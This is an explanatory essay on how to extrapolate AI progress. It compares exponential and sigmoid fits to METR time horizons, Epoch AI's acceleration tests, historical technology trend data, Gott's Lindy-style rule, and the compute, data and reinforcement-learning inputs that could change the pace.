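When a sigmoid reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time is only 11 per cent longer than at the start. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, it is twice as long. On a logarithmic chart, the curve reaches this point when its slope has fallen to half its early value.

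METR gives two reasons for not fitting a sigmoid to its horizons. It had seen no sign of growth slowing, and small differences in data from the early part of a sigmoid can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The table supports the second reason. The first is an empirical claim that the Pennsylvania researchers dispute.

### Which years to measure

A forecaster who assumes exponential growth still has to choose which years to use for estimating the doubling time. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's enlarged task suite. Three doubling times that METR calculated with that suite give three different forecasts for November 2026.

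| Period measured | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

For the middle row, a year contains 365 ÷ 131, or 2.79, doublings, and 320 minutes × 2^2.79 is about 37 hours. The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, though all three use the same measure, starting point and formula. Estimating the doubling time over a long period reduces the effect of chance in individual models' results, but it includes years when developers trained AI differently. A short period is closer to present conditions but relies on few models, since METR's enlarged suite covered only 11 record-setting models in total.

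The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt got a similar spread in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by then, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

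In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, recalls that in January the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and the same chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

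METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours lies between the two slower forecasts and close to Cotra's original median, but it comes from new, harder tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model had not changed. If the new tasks distorted the November figure by up to that much in either direction, the undistorted figure could be anywhere from 17 to 42 hours, a range that includes both slower forecasts. Calculating the doubling time from Opus 4.5's figure and the November figure also gives about 156 days, while METR's own estimate in the November update was about 110.

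The starting point is uncertain too. The 89-day doubling time gives 49 hours from the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval, and the 196-day doubling time gives 44 hours from the top. The result counts against 92 hours, but it doesn't show which period was the right one to use.

### Whether growth has sped up

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to the earlier data and see how well they predict the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April with eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, recorded its prediction errors over the following months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated.

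On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means that exponential growth switched to a faster rate. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data almost as well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The pair of lines forecasts continued growth at the new rate, while the most extreme of the accelerating curves reaches infinity on a definite date.

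WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Also, only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, so the comparison is better evidence of past acceleration than of how growth will end.

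Later figures don't show a slowdown. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success, so the two rates mean doubling times of about 111 and 130 days. The gap may reflect differences between the two indexes.

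The Indian Express, reporting on METR's investigation, gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index, but Naam points out that much of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders even if the best available AI isn't improving any faster, so a trend for AI as a whole should use the best model from any company. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's explanation for the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

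### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most detailed statistical case for a plateau. It fits a sigmoid to data from 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art on its original 170 tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had said in its original paper that a sigmoid would put the inflection point far in the future.

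Growth appeared to slow in the preprint's data. On the original tasks, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, o3 94 minutes in April, GPT-5 138 minutes in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 173 minutes in November. The doubling times between those models are 68, 204 and 319 days. But the interval for the last model ran from 81 to 411 minutes, which is consistent with either a plateau or a sharp rise. Opus 4.5 came out the same month and reached 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the preprint's 15 models do not include Opus 4.5.

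The sigmoid's better fit also depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve that minimised squared error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 20 per cent more than its measured 173. The error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is larger in minutes, about 35 against 5.4, so it counts more under Ge and colleagues' method. The error for GPT-4 is larger in logarithms, so it counts more under METR's.

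| Model | Error in minutes | Squared | Error in doublings | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 34.6 | 1,197 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The newer model's error counts about 41 times as much as GPT-4's when measured in minutes, but GPT-4's counts about 14 times as much as the newer model's when measured in doublings. A curve fitted in minutes or hours therefore has to pass close to the last few models, and the earlier ones barely affect it, even though they cover most of the period. In a curve fitted in logarithms, a doubling from two seconds to four counts as much as one from two hours to four.

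A logarithmic scale suits a question about growth rates better, because the errors in METR's horizons are roughly proportional to the horizons. But it gives GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as much influence as GPT-5, and a forecaster may reasonably care more about the recent models. Forecasters should choose the scale before they compare fits. The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, equivalent to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favoured the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise that error and METR had not fitted its exponential that way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

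### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a cause. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of its base ability, which comes from ordinary training, and a boost from training in reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fit estimates the two constants labelled *γ*. For a system without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1 and only base ability counts. Base ability and reasoning each follow a sigmoid over time. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

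On this account, growth looked steady because a second technology took over as the first ran out. Ge and colleagues argue that continued growth would need a third, and that no one can tell from statistics whether one will arrive. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But they also write that the data do not support exponential growth, and in their conclusion they describe progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". Fifteen data points and a fit that depends on the choice of scale support the claim that forecasts are fragile much better than they support these stronger claims.

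Time horizons kept rising in later models. In February 2026, the month of the preprint, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Even the low end of its interval, about 5 hours, is well above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes. METR's enlarged task suite can't easily explain the difference. It raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 per cent, and the same increase would bring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to only about four and a half hours.

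The two-part forecast was also too low. Doubling every 196 days from 173 minutes gives a little over six hours by July 2026, roughly where the forecast starts to flatten. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level five months earlier. Each part can at most double after its inflection point, so the forecast could rise less than fourfold from there, to at most about 26 hours. The ceiling was probably much lower, because base ability had been past its inflection point for a year and a half. Public models reached 27 hours in November, although on different tasks.

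Better evidence about base ability appeared later in 2026, when OpenAI published a history of its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 was large. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test with. Zvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

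If the chart is right, Ge and colleagues correctly identified a plateau in base ability, at least at OpenAI, but the plateau ended. They could reply that growth resumed because of one of the breakthroughs for which they had made an exception. But a forecast of a plateau "unless there is a breakthrough" can't fail if any continued growth counts as proof of a breakthrough. To make the forecast testable, they would need to specify beforehand what counts as one.

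### How successive sigmoids add up

When one ability multiplies another, their growth rates add. If base ability doubles in a year and reasoning multiplies the result by four, total ability grows eightfold, or three doublings. A long period of exponential growth can therefore consist of shorter bursts that each level off.

Suppose a new technique arrives every year, and each one eventually multiplies the horizon by eight, mostly within a year of its introduction. After four years the horizon has grown by a factor of 8^4, or about 4,100, doubling every four months on average. If no fifth technique arrives, growth stops within about a year. Nobody could predict this from the curve for the first four years, because it contains no information about a technique that hasn't been invented yet.

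Ge and colleagues prove a related result about a fixed set of technologies whose inflection points come at regular intervals. Before the first inflection point, all of them contribute to growth. As each one levels off, the total grows more slowly, and it flattens after the last one does. On a logarithmic chart, this would look like a line that gradually becomes less steep. METR's line became steeper after 2023, so either new sources of improvement appeared or the existing ones were still accelerating.

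Scott Alexander uses airspeed records as an example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Three or four generations of engines each improved, reached a limit and gave way to the next. The succession ended with ramjets at around 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster. A trend can therefore continue after one technology reaches its limit, but only if another technology replaces it.

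Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but his main objection is that this is no reason to expect it to happen now. His examples include repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would steady, and repeated energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would slow. Both trends continued year after year. He gives first place to Ge and colleagues' paper.

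These cases show that forecasters can repeatedly predict a bend too early, but not how often they do, because Alexander chose cases where forecasters had made that mistake. Someone could make a similar collection of trends that people extended too far, starting with von Foerster's equation. Alexander's more useful advice is to study whatever produces the trend. In an epidemic, the number of people who can catch the disease sets a ceiling, which a forecaster can estimate while cases are still doubling. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and Alexander's rule for estimating how long a poorly understood trend will last gives only a rough default.

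### When larger or newer models do worse

An ability can also decline. In 2022 researchers held a contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 winning tasks. In one, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models had memorised the saying more thoroughly and were more likely to give the usual ending. Other tasks contained an easier problem that resembled the real one, or examples that were correct but suggested the wrong rule.

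Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models trained with up to five times as much compute on the 11 tasks. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell as models grew and then rose again, and on the last it rose throughout. They suggested that medium-sized models are capable enough to do the easier, wrong task, while the largest can ignore it. For example, given a question containing "not", a small model might guess, a medium one might answer as if the "not" were missing, and a large one might take it into account.

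Anyone who extended the falling part of those curves would have predicted steadily worse results from larger models. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in which performance rose with size and then fell. The models in both papers are now old, but the results show that a trend's direction can be temporary too.

More recent reversals have mostly occurred between successive products, which differ in many ways besides size. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than o1 on questions about people, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on customer support. Such declines may come from a change in what developers rewarded or from a trade-off between skills, so they are weak evidence that AI in general is about to get worse. A score can also fall because the test changed, as happened with AA-Omniscience in October 2026.

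### Observations that would indicate a real bend

The most direct sign of a slowdown would be a longer doubling time on an unchanged set of tasks. Suppose horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months and then start doubling every 7.2 months, as they would on a sigmoid curve at half its ceiling. After six months, the horizon would have grown 1.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold, a difference that could fall within METR's intervals. After a year, it would have grown 3.2-fold instead of tenfold, which would be much harder to miss, so confirming a slowdown of this size would take about a year.

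The tasks must also be long enough to test the last model in the series. A flat line near 16 hours on METR's 228-task suite would show that the test had reached its limit. The harder tasks from November 2026 could start a new series if METR keeps them unchanged.

A few months without a new record are weak evidence of a plateau, because progress arrives in separate releases. The small rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked like a plateau until METR measured Opus 4.5. Frequent releases can instead make growth look stronger than it is. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between record-setting models before comparing curves.

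A real change in the trend, whether a speedup or a stall, should also appear at several companies and on several measures. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to show a leap in 2026, when it reached about 16 hours on METR's chart. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far from the existing trend on the broader ECI, and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. He also thought that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models.

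Evidence about the separate sources of progress could reveal a change in the trend earlier. The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years, but reasoning kept the models improving. A plateau would be much more likely if perplexity stopped improving again, further reasoning training also brought smaller gains, and no third method made up the difference. The equivalent evidence for a reversal would be newer models from several companies doing worse than their predecessors for more than one generation, on the same private questions and with the same harness.

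Results published by November 2026 show no such bend on software tasks with checkable answers. The Indian Express reported that METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic. Open-ended work has a shorter record, so a later plateau in judgement or research taste could be harder to recognise than one in coding.

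## How long technological trends last

Records of AI's recent progress cover only a few years, too few to show how often such trends change. Researchers have used the longer histories of other technologies to measure how far a forecaster can safely extend a trend.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles. If that percentage is 20 per cent, a $100 product will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

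Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years and costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling, costs fall about 10.6 per cent a year. The forecasts differ if factories stop expanding and repeat their latest year's output every year. The next doubling of cumulative production then takes 3.4 years, the one after it 6.8 and the one after that 13.7. Under Wright's law, costs then fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law they keep falling 10.6 per cent a year.

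Past data rarely show which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if production mostly grew exponentially. A long, steady trend over time may therefore depend on growth in something else, in which case it will bend when that growth stops.

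### Forecasting 53 technologies from the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested Moore's law on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester and Japanese beer. For every possible past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes in cost, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

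Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random surprise. With an ordinary trend line, a forecaster expects costs to return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk each shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and expects errors to accumulate. In the simplest version, the standard error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, measured in logarithms, is approximately

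K × √(τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ under the root comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so if someone uses seven years of data to forecast seven years ahead, future shocks and error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally to the uncertainty. In longer forecasts from the same data, error in the growth rate contributes more.

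The squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years each tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well, however far ahead nearly all the forecasts looked. Costs fell slightly more slowly than the longest-range forecasts predicted, but up to 11 years ahead the difference could have been chance.

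They applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, with yearly shocks of around 15 per cent. Their formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| Year | Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.00 |
| 2018 | 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 |
| 2023 | 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.26 |
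| 2030 | 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.13 |

The central forecast is that the price will fall by 82 per cent by 2030, but the range runs from a fall of 98 per cent to a rise of 38 per cent. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5 per cent that the price will be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its size, even with 33 years of data.

Their results probably make trends look somewhat more dependable than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years they treated as unknown when forecasting, so a technology that improved for a while and then got worse was more likely to be left out.

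AI also falls outside the range of speeds in the study. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and most of the 53 became cheaper by less than 12 per cent a year. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, while METR's latest doubling time for AI's time horizon is 3.6 months. This comparison is loose because costs and time horizons are different quantities. But faster technologies also had larger shocks, which suggests using wider forecast ranges for AI than for solar modules.

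### Solar power and airspeed

The solar power and airspeed examples in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay are broadly right, but some details are wrong.

Alexander attributes the overly low solar projections to a "World Energy Organization", but the initials WEO on his chart stand for *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The scenario people usually quote assumes that governments do roughly what they have already announced, and the IEA does not call it a forecast. Successive editions still showed yearly installations staying about level, and the world then installed far more.

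He also writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but growth in the world's total solar capacity slowed from about 40 per cent a year between 2010 and 2015 to about 26 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020.

This slowdown was enough to make a simple extrapolation badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond calculated in 2015 that solar energy could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing on trend. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar panels supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation was therefore much too high, while the IEA's figure looks too low, since solar had already reached almost half of it with 26 years to go. A forecaster who expected the growth rate to fall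 gradually would have done better than either.

The jet airspeed record stopped rising in 1976. A Gloster Meteor, an early British jet, set a record of 976 km/h in 1945, and an American YF-12A reached 3,332 km/h in 1965, so the record doubled about every 11 years on average. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, raised it by another 6 per cent in July 1976, to 3,530 km/h, and no jet has officially beaten it in the fifty years since. If the earlier pace had continued, the record would be roughly 140,000 km/h in 2026, more than three times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

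Alexander explains this figure as the fundamental limit of ramjets, engines that compress air using only their forward speed. But the Blackbird had turbojets, which worked partly like ramjets at high speed because some of the air bypassed the engine core. The rocket-powered X-15 had also already flown faster than the Blackbird's record, reaching 7,274 km/h in 1967 after a bomber carried it into the air. Whether airspeed had reached a plateau by 1976 therefore depends on whether rocket planes count. A similar problem arises in AI when a new kind of model or harness replaces an old one.

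### Steps instead of a single S-curve

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance usually moved in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. The performance curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once, and sometimes never. Many writers on innovation had assumed that each technology follows one S-curve, starting below its older rival, overtaking it once and staying ahead.

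Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. Someone who had fitted a sigmoid to the flat period would have wrongly concluded that the technology had reached its limit.

The sample of fourteen technologies is small, but the finding is a reason to distrust both a ceiling estimated from a short plateau and a growth rate estimated from a recent jump. Plateaus still matter for near-term forecasts. If a technology had just begun a 20-year pause, a forecaster would be right to predict little progress by 2030, even if the technology was going to improve greatly in the 2040s.

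### Estimating from age alone

Sometimes a forecaster has no idea what keeps a trend going. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he had come at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50 per cent chance that he was in the middle half of it. In that case, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It fell 20 years after his visit.

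The general formula follows from the same assumption. Suppose a trend is *t* years old and will last *f* more years. If we observe it at a random moment, the share of its life that has already passed, t/(t + f), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least *s* more years if that share is no greater than t/(t + s), so

chance of lasting at least s more years = t/(t + s)

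A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance, or 78 per cent, of lasting another two years. Its chance of lasting another seven years is one half, so its median remaining life equals its current age.

Alexander applies the rule to AI by dating the trend from 2019, and he gets the 22 per cent right. But he also writes that we might expect the trend to last another seven years "on average", which is a mistake, because seven is the median and the mean is infinite. The mean is the area under the curve of survival chances. Over the next *S* years that area is

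t × ln(1 + S/t)

The expected remaining lifetime of a seven-year-old trend is 19 years if we count only the next century, 35 years if we count the next thousand years, and 83 years if we count the next million. It grows without limit as the period gets longer, because very long lifetimes, though improbable, still add enough to keep raising it.

The rule is often called *Lindy's law*, a name that the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took from a story about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. Mandelbrot's own version sets the mean remaining life, not the median, equal to the age. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that these versions are incompatible. He also describes a third, from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which something's health rises and falls at random until it drops below a fatal level. For a seven-year-old trend they give quite different answers:

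| Version | Chance of lasting s more years | Ends within two years | Median remaining | Mean remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean equals age | (t/(t + s))² | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Median equals age | t/(t + s) | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| Random changes in health | √(t/(t + s)) | 12% | 21 years | infinite |

Ord also explains why we can expect an older trend to last longer even if age hasn't made it sturdier. A radioactive atom doesn't change before it decays. If we know its half-life, its age doesn't help us predict how much longer it will last. If we don't know the half-life, each year without a decay is evidence that the half-life is long. Similarly, seven years of AI progress don't make the trend sturdier, but they are evidence against theories on which progress was likely to stop in any given year.

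### Where the rule's assumptions fail

Few people choose a random moment to ask how long a trend will last. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, says that he would not use his rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. People ask about AI because its progress has been striking. They may be asking early in the trend, like the wedding guests, or late in it, since interest in a share-price boom can be greatest just before the boom ends. It is hard to say which way this biases the rule for AI.

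The physicist Carlton Caves makes a deeper objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He argues that once we know a thing's age, it no longer helps to assume that we are observing it at a random moment in its lifetime. In his view, we should start with what we already believed about how long such things last, rule out durations shorter than the present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This method gives Gott's formula only if we can identify no relevant time scale. The formula gives a 50-year-old woman a one in three chance of living past 150, which is absurd because we know how long people live.

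Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his rule works for the whole group. That defence does little to support applying the rule to AI, because forecasters have also picked out AI for being unusual.

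Gott's main evidence is that his 95 per cent range was right for 295 of 312 world leaders in power in May 1993. But the range is so wide that it can be right nearly every time and still be of little use for planning. It runs from a thirty-ninth of the present age to 39 times it, which for a seven-year-old trend means anything from nine weeks to 273 years.

The start date can affect the answer as much as the formula does. If AI's trend began in 2012, when deep learning made its breakthrough in image recognition, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5 per cent chance of ending within two years. If it began in September 2024, when the first reasoning model came out, the chance is about 47 per cent.

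The estimate of how much longer a trend will last also depends on whether we measure its age in years or in doublings. METR's time horizons have grown from a few seconds in 2019 to 27 hours, or about fifteen doublings, though they were measured on different sets of tasks. If we use doublings, the median estimate is that the trend will last for another fifteen, which would take only four and a half years at 3.6 months each.

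A forecaster also has to decide what counts as an end. Alexander's version predicts when a trend will change shape, which can include speeding up. If the faster growth since 2024 was a change of shape, the trend that began in 2019 is already over. Solar power's growth rate fell by about a third after 2015, which might or might not count as an end. The 22 per cent is therefore the chance that AI will stop improving within two years only if "end" means that.

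### When to use knowledge of causes instead

Gott accepts that information about comparable cases can narrow his ranges, and he gives Bill Clinton's presidency as an example. In May 1993 Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days. From that number alone, Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding the constitution's term limits and the record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served another 2,795.

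Whenever forecasters know enough about a trend's causes to estimate a time scale of this kind, they should use that estimate instead of the rule. Suppose a seven-year-old trend depends on rapidly growing investment, which companies have secured for three more years but can't sustain much longer. The rule gives the trend a 70 per cent chance of lasting three more years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting seven. A forecaster who learns about the investment should raise the chance for three years and lower it for seven, unless something else could take over from investment. Age may still be a reasonable guide to causes that nobody can estimate directly, such as how long researchers will keep finding new methods when old ones run out.

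## What drives AI progress and could change its pace

AI developers need compute to train a model, algorithms that use the compute efficiently, and data for the model to learn from. Since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They also let finished models use more compute while working out an answer. Money and electricity limit nearly all of this, and a shortage of any input could slow progress.

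### The inputs and their limits

In 2024, Epoch AI published the figures below for training compute, algorithms, data, cost and power, so current rates may differ. The figure for reinforcement learning compares two OpenAI models, o1 from December 2024 and o3 from April 2025. The figure for answering comes from *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on how its own researchers use AI.

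| Input | Growth | Nearest constraint | Likely first sign in measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year | Supply of chips and power | Slower gains on most tests, at most companies |
| Algorithms | About a third of the compute needed for the same result each year | Compute for testing new ideas | A given score stops getting cheaper |
| Data | Developers likely to use up public human text between 2026 and 2032 | Good text, and tasks a computer can mark | Subjects with little material fall behind |
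| Reinforcement learning | About tenfold in four months | Its share of all training compute | Slower gains in coding and mathematics |
| Compute spent while answering | 62% in one month, for OpenAI's median researcher | Cost of each answer | Scores rise only at a higher price per task |
| Money | Cost of the largest training runs up 2.4 times a year | Revenue and investors' patience | Longer gaps between larger models |
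| Electricity | Power for the largest training runs doubles yearly | New power plants and grid connections | Delays to larger models |

Some of these constraints would make progress uneven without stopping it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If developers ran short of tasks that a computer can grade, models could keep getting better at proofs but improve little at judgement.

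Cost limits how much compute can be spent on answering. Developers train a model once, but they pay for its reasoning every time someone asks it a question. In October 2026 OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If that kept growing by 62 per cent a month, it would reach about $780,000 a day within a year. This growth rate will have to fall soon. Unless developers make reasoning cheaper, test scores that depend on longer reasoning will then rise more slowly.

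Rising prices can be an early sign of a shortage. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported in spring 2026 that the price of renting compute had risen by 30 per cent in four months, after historically falling by about 30 per cent a year. He read this as a possible sign that AI was making each chip more valuable. It could also mean that chip makers were not keeping up with demand, which would slow progress.

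### Why steady gains need growing inputs

Models tend to improve by similar amounts each time developers multiply compute by the same factor, so adding the same amount of compute every year produces smaller and smaller gains. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. *Effective compute*, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year as a result, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises it by about 13 points.

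The next table keeps that exchange rate and slows only the growth of training compute. The last column treats five ECI points as roughly one doubling of the time horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam attributes to Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 times | 14 | 4.3 months |
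| 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 8.5 | 7.1 months |
| None | 3 times | 6.2 | 9.7 months |

In the bottom row, developers use as much training compute as they did the year before, yet progress falls to less than half its earlier rate. The real slowdown would probably be worse. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so the threefold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink too.

The growth in the top row can't last indefinitely. If the cost of the largest training runs keeps multiplying by 2.4 each year, a $1 billion run today will be followed in five years by one that costs about $80 billion. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so a cut in investment would slow the trend only after a delay.

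The exchange rate itself can change, and in 2024 it seems to have done so.

### The faster pace since September 2024

Epoch AI calculates that the ECI frontier, the highest score any model has reached, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much this training could add. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1. R1, which the company built on the same base model and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

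Epoch AI's scores also suggest that reasoning wasn't the only cause of the speed-up. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The increase averaged 6 points a year, but the rate was 3 points a year in the first period and 11 in the second. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so the first rate could have been as high as 7, which is still clearly slower than the second. Something other than reasoning had improved by mid-2024, unless the newer benchmarks exaggerate the gaps between models, as Lewis suspects.

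A new technique can raise scores once or make them rise faster from then on. With reasoning models, scores have so far kept rising at the faster rate. The frontier rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at the same rate from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### A forecast that reinforcement learning would run out of room

Early in 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A forecaster on an internet forum predicted at the time that growth would begin to slow that year and return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute.

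Suppose a company starts by using 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold every four months, as happened between o1 and o3, while its total compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would take up about 6 per cent of the total after four months, about 40 per cent after eight and all of it after ten. From then on, it could grow no faster than the total. On this account, much of the progress in 2024 and 2025 came from moving compute into a neglected part of training, which a company can do only once.

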